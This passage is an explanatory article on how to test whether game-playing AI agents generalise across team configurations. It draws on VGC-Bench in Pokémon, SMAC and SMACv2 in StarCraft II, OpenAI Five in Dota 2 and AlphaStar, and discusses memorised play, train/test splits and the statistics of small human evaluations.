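# How to Test Whether Game-Playing Agents Generalise Across Team Configurations

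## What does it mean for an agent to generalise across teams?

In many competitive games, players first choose a team of characters, units or cards, often with equipment for each, and then play with it. The best way to play depends on both sides' teams. A plan that suits a fast, fragile team can lose quickly with a slow, sturdy one, and a plan that beats one opposing team may fail against the next. An artificial agent that wins with one team has therefore not necessarily learned the game. Generalisation across teams is the ability to keep playing well when the teams change. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which fix the games, teams, opponents and scoring so that different groups can compare their agents.

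A team configuration is everything a player decides about their team before play starts, such as which characters it has and how each is equipped. Two configurations, one for each side, make a matchup. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies, a player picks one of three races and little else. In competitive Pokémon there are vastly more possible teams, which is why *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for generalisation across teams.

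### How the agents learn

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. In this research, the policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that takes in a description of the game and gives a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts those numbers. A zero-shot test puts the agent in a new situation without adjusting them further.

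Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent plays and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to good rewards more likely. In VGC-Bench the reward comes only at the end of a battle, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the algorithm has to infer from the result which of many earlier decisions helped.

In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and there is no need to find a human player. But the copies share the agent's habits, so it can become very good at beating its own style while rarely facing any other.

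Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate human play without a reward, by raising the probability that the network gives to the human's move in each recorded position. Angliss and colleagues collected more than 700,000 battle logs for this purpose from Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator. A cloned policy learns human mistakes as well as skill, and it tends to blend many players' styles into an average that no single player has. Researchers often start with a cloned policy and continue training it through self-play.

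Experimenters usually compare separately trained agents through cross-play, in which the agents play each other as opponents or as teammates. They report the result for each pair in a table. Self-play scores are unsuitable for this comparison because an agent wins about half its games against a copy of itself, however well it plays.

### Four things that can change

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for several different tests. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for training several agents in a shared environment, point out that the term often leaves unclear whether an agent succeeded zero-shot, after some fine-tuning, or only after retraining. They want evaluators to state what changes, when it changes and how much adaptation the test allows. For games with teams, four things can change between training and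 testing:

1. The agent's own team. The agent must use characters, or combinations of characters, that it did not control in training.
2. The opposing team. The agent keeps a familiar team and faces unfamiliar threats.
3. The opponent's way of playing. Both teams may be familiar, but whoever controls the other side makes different decisions from the opponents in training.
4. The teammates' way of playing. Where several agents share a side, an agent may have to cooperate with partners that follow other habits.

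An agent can cope with one of these and fail at another. Suppose it trained by self-play with a single team on both sides. Giving it a second team changes what it controls, while having it face a human who uses the original team changes only the opponent's decisions. Many practical tests change both the teams and the opponent's decisions. In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) entered a Pokémon agent on Showdown's public ladder, where players earn ratings by playing whoever they are matched with. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets against humans with a fairly modest average rating. Those opponents used their own teams and strategies, so Yu could not tell from a loss alone whether an unfamiliar team or an unfamiliar strategy was to blame. Yu accepts that ladder play only partially tests generalisation across opposing teams.

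### Pokémon VGC in brief

Video Game Championships (VGC) is the official tournament series for Pokémon, a family of games in which players command creatures, also called Pokémon, in turn-based battles. Each player prepares a team of six, choosing for each Pokémon a species, a passive ability, an item to hold, up to four moves, and a distribution of points over its stats, the numbers that set its speed, strength and toughness. Types such as fire, water and grass determine which attacks hurt a Pokémon most. In *Pokémon Scarlet* and *Violet*, the games that VGC-Bench simulates, each Pokémon also has a Tera type, and once per battle a player may switch one Pokémon to its Tera type.

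A battle opens with team preview. Each player sees the opponent's six Pokémon and secretly selects four of their own to bring, two to start on the field and two to wait in reserve. There are 15 ways to pick the starting pair and 6 ways to pick the reserves from the remaining four, so each player has 90 options. Each turn, both players simultaneously choose actions for their active Pokémon, up to two per side. A player wins by knocking out all four Pokémon the opponent brought.

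Neither side sees the other's choice in time to react, so a good player has to be somewhat unpredictable. Yu's example is Protect, a move that blocks attacks on its user but wastes the turn if the opponent aims elsewhere. Chance also matters, since attacks can miss or do more damage than usual.

Official events use open team sheets. Under The Pokémon Company's *Video Game Rules, Formats, & Penalty Guidelines* for *Scarlet* and *Violet*, players see the opposing team's species, abilities, items, moves and Tera types, but not its stats. An agent therefore has most of the opposing team configuration from the start. Besides the exact stats, it lacks information about which two Pokémon are in reserve and what the opponent intends to do in the current turn.

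Pokémon teams pursue very different strategies. Angliss and colleagues mention teams that control the weather, teams that control the speed of the Pokémon on the field, and teams that stop the opponent from switching, with many hybrids. They add that even expert humans struggle to carry a strategy from one matchup to another. Those experts have an easier task than agents in VGC-Bench in one respect, because the official rules require them to keep the same team for the whole event, while the agents must play many teams of their own as well as face many opposing ones. The agents do not have to adapt to unfamiliar teammates, because a single policy controls the whole side.

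### The objective, written out

Angliss and colleagues treat a battle as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player receives a team at random before the battle, and the quantity of interest is player 1's average result:

$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{c_1,c_2\sim U(\mathcal{C})}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\Gamma_{c_1,c_2}(\pi_1,\pi_2)}\big[R(s_T)\big]\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The state at the end of the battle is $s_T$, and the reward $R(s_T)$ is +1 if player 1 has won and −1 if player 2 has. The players' policies are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and their teams are $c_1$ and $c_2$. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the full course of one battle. The distribution $\Gamma_{c_1,c_2}(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ gives the probability of each trajectory when those policies play with those teams, given the randomness in the players' choices and the game's rolls. The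 symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an expected value, in effect the average over a very large number of tries. The inner average therefore covers many battles in one matchup.

The outer average is over matchups. Each player independently draws a team from $U(\mathcal{C})$, the uniform distribution over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of all legal team configurations. One policy can play every matchup because its observation describes all twelve Pokémon, so the network can, in principle, play differently with different teams.

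Converting the result to a win rate takes one line. If player 1 wins a fraction $p$ of battles, then

$$V = p\cdot(+1)+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{V+1}{2}.$$

A value of 0 means that player 1 wins half the time, and a value of 0.4 means 70%.

Averaging over matchups can hide a player's weakness with a particular team. Suppose a toy game has two legal teams, A and B, and so four equally likely matchups. Player 1 wins 90% of battles with A against A, 80% with A against B, 50% with B against A and 20% with B against B. The average is 60%, or $V = 0.2$, even though the player wins only 35% of battles with team B. Unfair matchups don't bias the comparison between policies, because both players draw from the same set of teams and each gets the stronger team equally often. Two copies of one policy therefore score exactly 0, however unequal the teams are.

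The benchmark's stated goal is an equilibrium, in which player 1's policy maximises $V$ against the player 2 policy that reduces it most. Player 1's policy therefore has to do well against the worst-case opponent, but only on average over the teams, so a few hopeless matchups among very many would barely affect $V$.

### Where 10^139 comes from

Angliss and colleagues estimate that $\mathcal{C}$ contains about 10^139 configurations for one side. They derive this figure in an appendix to the earlier version of their paper, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), *VGC-Bench*. Most of the count comes from the stats.

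A Pokémon's stats depend partly on its nature, which usually raises one stat and lowers another. The game has 25 natures, but five have identical effects, which leaves 21 distinct ones. The player also has 510 points to spread over six stats, with at most 252 in any one. Points take effect only in steps of four, so the player is sharing 127 steps among six stats, with at most 63 in each, and there are 246,774,528 ways to do that. Multiplying by 21 gives about 5.2 billion stat allocations for a single Pokémon.

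The other choices are simpler, though some of the inputs are rough estimates. The last column of the table shows how many powers of ten each choice adds to the count for a team of six. These figures can be summed because multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents.

| Choice | Options | Powers of ten for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 6 different ones from about 750 | 14.38 |
| Moves | 4 from about 100 that a species can learn (3,921,225 sets) | 39.56 |
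| Ability | 3 | 2.86 |
| Held item | 223 | 14.09 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.81 |
| Tera type | 19 | 7.67 |
| Stats | 5.2 billion | 58.29 |
| Total | | 138.66 |

That total is 4.6 × 10^138, which the paper rounds to 10^139. The calculation leaves out the rule against two Pokémon holding the same item, but enforcing it would remove only about 7% of the teams.

A larger omission has the opposite effect. Each of a Pokémon's six stats also has a hidden value with 32 possible settings, and the calculation leaves these values out because players almost always choose the maximum. Including them would multiply the count by 32^36, to roughly 10^193. The published count is thus a compromise between what the rules permit and what people do, and it would change by dozens of powers of ten depending on which legal but rarely used options it included.

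To compare VGC with other games, Angliss and colleagues count the starting set-ups of all players together, which for VGC means squaring the figure for one player to get 10^278. Dota 2 has about 10^20, with two sides of five players each choosing from 126 heroes. StarCraft II has 81, from three races for each of two players and nine maps. The 2025 version of the paper gave 10^17 for Dota 2 and 9 for StarCraft II. The later version doubles the pool of heroes in its Dota 2 formula and adds the StarCraft II maps, but VGC's count is more than 250 orders of magnitude larger either way.

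The comparison favours Pokémon in one way, because it counts only the choices players make before a match. Much of the variety in Pokémon teams also exists in other games but arises during the match, as when Dota 2 players buy equipment or StarCraft II players build their armies.

### The teams that people bring

Almost none of the 10^139 teams has ever taken part in a battle. A team drawn uniformly from the legal set would usually be nonsense, with six Pokémon that each have four random moves from a list of a hundred, an arbitrary item and scattered stat points. Stats account for 58 of the 139 powers of ten, and much of that variation is trivial, such as moving four points from one stat to another. Yu, working with a newer game that allows about ten million stat spreads per Pokémon, writes that this number matters less than its size suggests. Yu's agent considers a short list of plausible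 spreads for each opposing Pokémon, taken mainly from human teams.

VGC-Bench also uses only a subset of the legal teams. Its software gathers teams that did well in real tournaments from VGCPastes, a public collection that players maintain. In the 2026 paper's experiments, an agent trains on at most 64 of these teams, and 72 others that no agent trained with serve as held-out teams. Yu's agent trained on 663 teams from the same repository. Angliss and colleagues reuse the formula for $V$ to define cross-play, but there $\mathcal{C}$ stands for the teams chosen for the evaluation. The reported results therefore average over dozens of teams at most, whereas the formula in the problem statement averages over 10^139.

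The average over the smaller pool is more useful for most purposes, since there is little need for an agent that plays well with random, incoherent teams. But it only supports the claim that an agent plays well with the kinds of team that succeed in tournaments. Even then, it loosely reflects real play, because drawing teams uniformly from the pool gives a rare team the same weight as one used by half the field.

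The pool also goes out of date. According to Victory Road's *Pokémon Champions — Regulations*, official events moved from *Scarlet* and *Violet* to a new game, *Pokémon Champions*, in May 2026. The six-and-four format, double battles and open team lists stayed, but the list of permitted Pokémon now changes with each set of regulations, and the 17 June change added 22. MetaVGC's *VGC Regulations & Formats* lists 224 legal Pokémon and 148 items for the 2026 World Championships, compared with 750 and 223 in the estimate. Those two changes alone would reduce 10^139 to about 10^134. They would also make many of the tournament teams in VGC-Bench illegal, and an agent trained on those teams would meet some Pokémon for the first time.

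## Why can success with one fixed team mislead?

An agent that wins with one team against one opposing team shows its strength in a single matchup, but a pool of 64 teams contains 64 × 64 = 4,096 matchups, and $V$ is the average win rate over all of them. Playing thousands of games in one matchup measures the win rate there precisely but puts almost no mathematical limit on $V$. An agent that wins every game there could still have an overall win rate anywhere between about 0.02% and 100%.

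A win with one fixed team shows that the policy can beat that opponent with that team under those rules, and therefore that the training method can produce a policy that good. Some skill usually carries over to other teams because real matchups resemble one another, but the win doesn't show how much, or why the policy won. The agent may have learned a routine that fits only one starting position, or the opponent may not have played enough games to find a weakness. Unless both sides had the same team, the agent may also have won because its team was better.

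### SMAC: winning without watching the battle

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 small battles in StarCraft II, each on its own map, with no bases or economy to manage. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. On the map 3s_vs_5z, for example, three stalkers fight five zealots and have to keep retreating and shooting to survive. Both armies and their starting positions are the same in every game on a map, and researchers usually train and test on the same map. By 2022 the best algorithms were winning nearly every game on most maps.

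Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether an agent has to look at the battle to get such scores. They trained policies that received only the current timestep and the agent's own identity. These policies are called "open-loop" because they act without feedback from the battle. For comparison, they also trained ordinary policies that saw the usual information about nearby units as well. They used two standard algorithms. MAPPO adjusts a policy directly, while QMIX learns to estimate how much reward the team's possible actions will bring. They tried open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

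| Maps | Result of the timestep-only policies |
|---|---|
| bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z | MAPPO did as well as with normal inputs |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | MAPPO did much worse than with normal inputs but still had a high win rate |
| 2c_vs_64zg | MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well |
| MMM2 | QMIX did well |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor | Neither algorithm learned a good policy |

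The enemy has more units on all four maps in the last row. On corridor, six zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings. Being outnumbered can't be the whole explanation, because the learning side is also outnumbered on 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m. A larger disadvantage plausibly leaves less room for small mistakes, so the units have to react to what is happening.

A short argument shows why a fixed start makes this possible. Suppose that every game begins in the same state $s_0$ and that the game has no randomness, so the next state depends only on the current state and the team's joint action: $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, one that does look at the state. Its first action is $a_0^*=\pi^*(s_0)$, which always leads to the same next state, which always leads to the same second action, and so on:

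$$s_0 \rightarrow a_0^* \rightarrow s_1^* \rightarrow a_1^* \rightarrow s_2^* \rightarrow \cdots$$

One could write down the list $a_0^*, a_1^*, a_2^*, \ldots$ in advance. A policy that plays entry $t$ at timestep $t$ does exactly as well as $\pi^*$ without observing anything. It uses the agent's identity only to pick out that unit's part of the joint action. If the enemy army had different units or stood somewhere else, the list could be wrong from the first entry. Randomness makes the list fail more gradually, as the battle drifts into states that the list does not fit. SMAC has some randomness, and the experiment measured whether it is enough to matter.

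The timestep-only policies did get some information about the battle through SMAC's available-actions mask, which rules out attacks on enemies beyond firing range. A policy can therefore give "attack enemy 3" a high probability throughout, and the unit will start shooting when enemy 3 comes within range. Ordinary agents receive the same mask, so the mask doesn't make their scores stronger evidence of tactical understanding.

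In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained three ordinary QMIX policies on each map and recorded 12,288 battles from each policy. They then trained a new network to reproduce the policies' Q-values from these recordings with some of the inputs hidden. A Q-value estimates the total reward still to come if the team takes a given action now. Even with all the information about both armies hidden, the typical error was at most about 12% of the average Q-value on every map except 5m_vs_6m, where it was 21%, compared with 14% with no inputs hidden. On 27m_vs_30m, the corresponding errors were 5.1% and 3.6%.

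This is weaker evidence than the first experiment. On corridor, the error with everything hidden was only 7.8%, even though no timestep-only policy learned to play that map. The reward still to come depends heavily on how much of the battle is left, so the time alone should predict much of it. Choosing well between two actions depends on the difference between their Q-values, which may be far smaller than 7.8% of the average. The low errors do suggest that a trained team's battles go much the same way each time.

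The two experiments show that an agent could score well on many SMAC maps by memorising its moves, so a high score there is poor evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar battle. They do not prove that ordinary SMAC agents memorise. A timestep-only policy failed on every map of SMACv2, the replacement that Ellis and colleagues built with random units and starting positions.

### VGC-Bench: fifteen games against people

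In VGC-Bench, Angliss and colleagues tested their strongest agent against three people who were told to find a way to exploit it. The agent had been trained by behaviour cloning, then by self-play with a single team. The games were mirror matches, in which both sides use the same team. Each tester played five in a row, with unlimited time to think.

The agent won all five games against the intermediate player and two of five against the advanced player, Jiaheng Hu, who is one of the paper's authors. It won at least one game against the expert, Aaron Traylor, a former regional champion who has competed in several World Championships. Angliss and colleagues believe no AI system had beaten an expert at VGC before.

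Five games say little about a win rate. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true win rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Its lower end is the win rate $p$ at which a score at least this good would have only a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the one at which a score this low or lower would have only a 2.5% chance. For five wins in five games, the upper end is 100% and the lower end follows from the chance of winning five in a row:

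$$p^5 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.478.$$

For two wins in five, the two ends solve

$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.053,$$

$$(1-p)^5+5p(1-p)^4+10p^2(1-p)^3 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.853.$$

So five wins in five games are compatible with any win rate from 47.8% to 100%, and two wins in five with any from 5.3% to 85.3%. The results don't establish that the advanced player was harder to beat. If the agent had the same chance against both players, seven wins in ten games would still split as unevenly as five and two about one time in six. Against the expert, an agent with a 20% chance of winning each game would win at least one of five about 67% of the time.

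These calculations also assume that the chance of winning stayed constant, which it probably did not. The testers reported that the agent was strong at first but played noticeably worse in certain positions, and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. If so, the agent would probably have done worse over a longer series than it did over five games. Angliss and colleagues call these evaluations "intentionally anecdotal" and want more comprehensive human testing before anyone draws stronger conclusions.

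A mirror match with one team also removes much of what makes VGC difficult. The agent sees the same six opposing Pokémon at every team preview. The opponent's stats, which an open team sheet leaves out, are identical to its own, so the network can learn them as constants. The agent trained on human games with many teams during behaviour cloning, but all its self-play was with this one. The testers presumably had much less practice with it.

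### OpenAI Five: who picks the heroes

OpenAI's Dota 2 matches show how much can depend on the choice of team. Players normally pick their characters, called heroes, in a draft before the game. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, controlled each of its five heroes with a separate copy of the same neural network. In June 2018 it was playing a narrow version of the game in which both teams always had the same five heroes.

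For a public event on 5 August, OpenAI widened the pool to 18 heroes and dropped the mirror match. The rules still banned some items and all summoned or illusory units. They also gave each side five invulnerable couriers, the units that carry items to heroes, instead of the normal game's one courier that can die.

The opponents were five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI Five drafted its own heroes for the first two games. It had no separate drafting policy, but its network had an output that estimated its chance of winning. Engineers created an artificial opening frame for every possible pair of line-ups, read off the estimate for each and searched for the best picks. With 18 heroes and no repeats there are 8,568 ways to fill one side and 1,287 ways to fill the other, which gives about 11 million pairs. For the third game the audience chose OpenAI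 Five's heroes and deliberately picked a bad line-up. OpenAI (2018) reported these results:

| Game | Who picked OpenAI Five's heroes | Its estimated chance before play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI Five | 95% | Won in 21:37 |
| 2 | OpenAI Five | 76.2% | Won in 24:53 |
| 3 | The audience | 2.9% | Lost in 35:47 |

The third game is not clear evidence that the agent failed to generalise, because the heroes were not new to it. In each training game OpenAI drew both teams at random from the pool, so the agent had practised with every hero and with many odd combinations. The line-up may have been close to hopeless for anyone. To find out, OpenAI would have had to swap sides and give the audience's heroes to the human team.

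The same doubt applies to the two wins. Before anyone had moved, the network estimated that it had a 95% chance of winning the first game, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even. The wins therefore show that OpenAI Five's drafting and play were strong in combination, but we can't tell from them how much was due to good play and how much to a favourable matchup.

The later matches had the same problem. In an appendix, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list OpenAI Five's 24 major games between June 2018 and April 2019. Grouping them by where the heroes came from gives this record:

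| Source of the heroes | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror match | 6 | 0 |
| Draft | 9 | 2 |
| Pre-set line-ups | 3 | 2 |
| "Reverse drafted" | 1 | 0 |
| Audience draft | 0 | 1 |

The agent never lost a mirror match, but the table can't show that mirror matches were easier for it, because four of the six were against OpenAI staff and audience volunteers in June 2018, and the opponents and the agent's amount of training changed throughout. Both losses with a normal draft came against the professional team Team Secret, four days after the August event. The two losses with pre-set line-ups came later that month at The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) mentions three changes since the event 17 days earlier: much stronger opponents, line-ups from a third party, and the normal single courier, with which the agent had trained for only six days.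 OpenAI did not blame the courier and thought that the agent needed more training and bug fixes. The agent later won all three games it played against other professional teams with pre-set line-ups from The International, which suggests that the line-ups were not the main problem either.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games with a pool of 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairs of line-ups and 117 allow about 2.2 × 10^16, so the line-ups in these matches came from less than a billionth of the possible pairs in the full game.

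Berner and colleagues write that winning one showmatch "does not prove a broad understanding" of the challenges that human players can present. OpenAI therefore opened the agent to the public for four days, during which it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if the 3,140 abandoned games counted as wins are excluded. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 human teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. This is good evidence that the agent could handle a wide range of human play with the supported heroes, but the games did not include the other 100 heroes.

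### AlphaStar: one race and one map, then three races

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent from the AI company DeepMind, is a useful comparison because DeepMind tested it in a narrow setting and then in a much wider one. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reported 5–0 victories over two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The agents had trained only for games in which both sides played the Protoss race on one map, Catalyst LE. DeepMind chose one race to shorten training and reduce variance in its internal results. TLO normally plays Zerg professionally, so the restriction also kept him from using his usual race, though he was still a very strong Protoss player.

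AlphaStar's matches used the full rules of StarCraft II, and DeepMind described them as played "without any game restrictions", but both sides' races and the map were fixed. The agents also received data on all visible units across the map at once, while a human has to move a camera to see them. MaNa later beat a prototype that used a camera, but the prototype had trained for only seven days, so this loss alone doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

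Another difference from the VGC-Bench games is that DeepMind drew its agents from a mixture of trained policies without replacement. A player who found a weakness in one agent could not count on finding it in the next, so ten straight wins are weak evidence of how well a single agent would have held up against someone who kept studying it.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the later version in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with a camera-like view and stricter limits on how fast it could act.

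| | Matches announced in January 2019 | Battle.net evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's race | Protoss | Protoss, Terran and Zerg, with a separate agent for each |
| Opponent's race | Protoss | Any |
| Maps | 1 | 4 |
| Opponents | 2 professionals | Ladder players matched by rating |
| Result | 10 wins, 0 losses | Ratings of 6,275 (Protoss), 6,048 (Terran) and 5,835 (Zerg) |

On average, the three agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but a Protoss-only test would have missed the 440-point rating gap between the Protoss and Zerg agents. Under the rating formula that Vinyals and colleagues use, a player with that advantage should win about 78% of games. The size of the gap is uncertain because each final rating rests on only 30 games beyond the mid-training evaluation.

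Even the wider evaluation left some questions unanswered. Each network controlled only one race but faced all three, which tests generalisation across opposing teams much more than across the agent's own. Blizzard, the game's publisher, changed the pool of maps a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind used only the four maps that remained from the old pool, so the agents never had to play on a new one. Vinyals and colleagues also note that anonymous games don't directly measure how easily an opponent could exploit the agent over repeated play. In the October announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

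### What a narrow test is good for

Single-team results are still useful. A mirror match is an unusually clean test of play, because neither side can win through a better team. A better team therefore can't explain the VGC-Bench agent's win over Traylor, whereas OpenAI Five's drafts may have contributed to its wins. SMAC similarly leaves out StarCraft's economy so that researchers can study how units fight together, and its restricted setting is a problem only because the start never varies.

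A narrow setting also takes much less compute, which helps in experiments that need many training runs. To find out which parts of AlphaStar's training mattered, Vinyals and colleagues removed or replaced them in turn, using only Protoss against Protoss on one map. The ladder evaluation covered nine pairings of races on four maps, and repeating every comparison in all 36 combinations would have taken far more compute. In the narrow setting they could show, for instance, that an agent trained without human replays reached an internal rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method. They could not show that the methods would rank the same way for Zerg on another map, though a difference that large would probably not disappear.

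One setting is enough when the question is only whether an agent can reach a certain level at all. According to Vinyals and colleagues, no StarCraft bot had previously beaten professionals or even strong casual players, so ten wins in a row showed that a bot could beat professionals, even though the games used a single race and map. Failure in a narrow setting can be even more informative, because an agent that can't win with one team after extensive practice is unlikely to do well with many.

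It is harder to infer from a narrow success how the same method would perform in a wider setting. In January 2019 DeepMind predicted that its training method would work for any race. Later results confirmed this, but the agents needed new training. Each one used 32 specialised chips for 44 days, about six times the chip time of the earlier agents, which each used 16 chips for 14 days.

A similar extension worked less well for OpenAI. Training had slowed little when it went from 5 heroes to 18, and OpenAI expected the same with more. But OpenAI (2019) reported that after several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, its agents had reached only about the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes. They were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG, the world champions, so OpenAI used 17 heroes for that match.

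## How should teams be divided between training and testing?

A split is the rule for which team configurations an agent trains with and which it faces only in the test. Two researchers can both report that an agent plays well with new teams, even though one changed a single item and the other introduced Pokémon that the agent had never encountered.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. In an in-distribution test, the training and test situations come from the same probability distribution, as when a researcher shuffles 100 tournament teams, trains on 80 and tests on the other 20. In an out-of-distribution test, they come from different distributions, as when an agent trains on teams that control the weather and is tested with teams that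 control speed. The survey covers only agents that learn alone, but the distinction also applies to team games if the two teams count as part of the situation. Unseen teams are not necessarily out-of-distribution, since the 20 test teams in the first example are new to the agent but come from the same distribution as the 80 training teams.

### Five ways to split

| Split | Example in Pokémon | What a good score supports |
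|---|---|---|
| Fresh random draws | One generator makes new teams for every battle, in training and in testing | The agent copes with the generator's usual output |
| Fixed list of held-out teams | Train on 64 tournament teams, test on 72 others | The agent can use teams from the same source that it never practised with |
| New combinations of familiar parts | Two Pokémon each hold one item throughout training and swap items for the test | The agent has learned what each part does, apart from the teams it appeared in |
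| Parts never seen | The test teams include a species or item absent from training | The agent can cope with something it has no experience of |
| Later version of the game | Train on teams from before a rules change, test on teams from after it | The agent would survive an update without retraining |

How hard a test is depends on which kind of choice differs from training. Speed is a number, so an agent trained with speeds of 50 and 150 has some basis for handling 100. Species and items have no natural order. Kirk and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise, from easiest to hardest, across values between those seen in training, new combinations of familiar unordered choices, values outside the training range, and unordered choices that never appeared in training. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle entirely unseen values correctly.

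Researchers often summarise a split by the generalisation gap, the training score minus the test score. An agent that wins 70% of games with its training teams and 60% with held-out teams has a gap of 10 points. An agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero, so Kirk and colleagues recommend judging by the test score first and using the gap only as a supplement. In competitive games, the gap also means little unless the opponent stays equally strong when the teams change, because if both players switch to unfamiliar teams, both may play worse while the win rate stays at 50%.

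### SMACv2 draws a new army for every battle

SMACv2 replaces SMAC's fixed armies with random ones. It has 15 maps, five for each StarCraft race: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. Before each battle, the software draws every unit on the learning side from three types. The enemy gets the same units, plus any extra ones, drawn the same way.

Two of a race's three unit types each have a 45% chance of being picked, and the third has a 10% chance. Ellis and colleagues kept the third type rare because it can distort the battle. Protoss has stalkers, zealots and the rare colossus, which is so powerful that a battle with many of them depends on which side uses them best. Terran's rare unit, the medivac, heals others and cannot attack. Zerg's is the baneling, which kills itself by exploding. When there were many banelings, the agents learned to hide in corners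 and wait for the enemy's banelings to blow themselves up.

SMACv2 also randomises starting positions. In "reflect" battles, the allied units appear at random points on one side of the map and the enemies appear at the mirror-image points. In "surround" battles, the allies start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. In SMAC, every unit could choose to attack from the same distance, and a short-ranged unit would then walk up to its target. SMACv2 instead uses each unit type's true sight and attack range, with a minimum attack range of 2 because close-combat units were otherwise too hard to use.

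The probabilities are the same in training and testing, so the test is in-distribution. It also doesn't hold any army back, and there are few armies to hold back. The number of ways to fill $n$ places from three types, ignoring order, is

$$\binom{n+2}{2}=\frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2},$$

which gives 21 compositions for five units, 66 for ten and 231 for twenty. When the armies are equal in size, the two sides have the same composition, so these are also the numbers of matchups.

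The chance of drawing $x$ and $y$ units of the common types and $z$ of the rare one is

$$P(x,y,z)=\frac{n!}{x!\,y!\,z!}\;0.45^{\,x+y}\;0.1^{\,z}.$$

A team of two stalkers, two zealots and a colossus, for example, has a probability of $30\times0.45^4\times0.1\approx12.3\%$. Ellis and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps. If a battle lasts 100 steps, a round figure for illustration, that makes 100,000 battles. The next table shows how often an agent training with five-unit Protoss teams would see each number of colossi in that many battles.

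| Colossi in the team | Probability | Expected battles in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 59,049 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 32,805 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 7,290 |
| 3 | 0.81% | 810 |
| 4 | 0.045% | 45 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1 |

Under that assumption, 20 of the 21 compositions would each come up at least 22 times in training on average, and the team of five colossi would come up once. Even with twenty units, fewer than one test battle in 5,000 would involve a composition that had not come up in training. Most of what is new in a test battle is therefore the positions, which practically never repeat exactly.

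By the same arithmetic, losing every battle with three or more colossi would lower an agent's win rate by less than one percentage point, so the average score would barely reflect this weakness. To find it, a researcher would have to generate rare teams on purpose, which SMACv2's software allows.

Ellis and colleagues measured how much each kind of variety matters by removing one kind at a time from the five-unit maps and retraining MAPPO. With fixed starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of battles. Using the units' true ranges made little difference. For every race, battles where all units were of one common type were easier than battles with the standard mixture, at least for the easiest type. They conclude that generalising across unit types is a significant part of the challenge. This conclusion is less secure than the one about starting positions, because some units are easier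 to win with. The enemy AI chases aggressively, and all-zealot or all-zergling teams could exploit this better than ranged units.

There is good evidence that SMACv2 requires agents to watch the battle. Timestep-only policies failed on every map. Ellis and colleagues also repeated their experiment on predicting Q-values, and found that hiding all information about both armies raised the typical error by 12% of the average Q-value for Protoss, 15% for Terran and 18% for Zerg, compared with at most 7% on any original SMAC map.

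The first baseline results, from 2022–23, covered QMIX, MAPPO and two related algorithms. Win rates were roughly even on maps with equal armies and very low when the enemy had extra units, especially with 20 units against 23. All the algorithms struggled most with Zerg. QMIX did much better than MAPPO on two of the Protoss maps, but MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. These scores came from a modest training budget and do not show how hard the benchmark is for current methods.

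### VGC-Bench sets whole teams aside

Random Pokémon teams are mostly nonsense, so VGC-Bench splits its collection of tournament teams instead of generating new ones. Angliss and colleagues trained agents with 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams, where each larger set contained the smaller ones. They repeated this with different teams for each of five training seeds (independent training runs with their own random numbers), so a conclusion doesn't rest on one team that happens to be easy to play.

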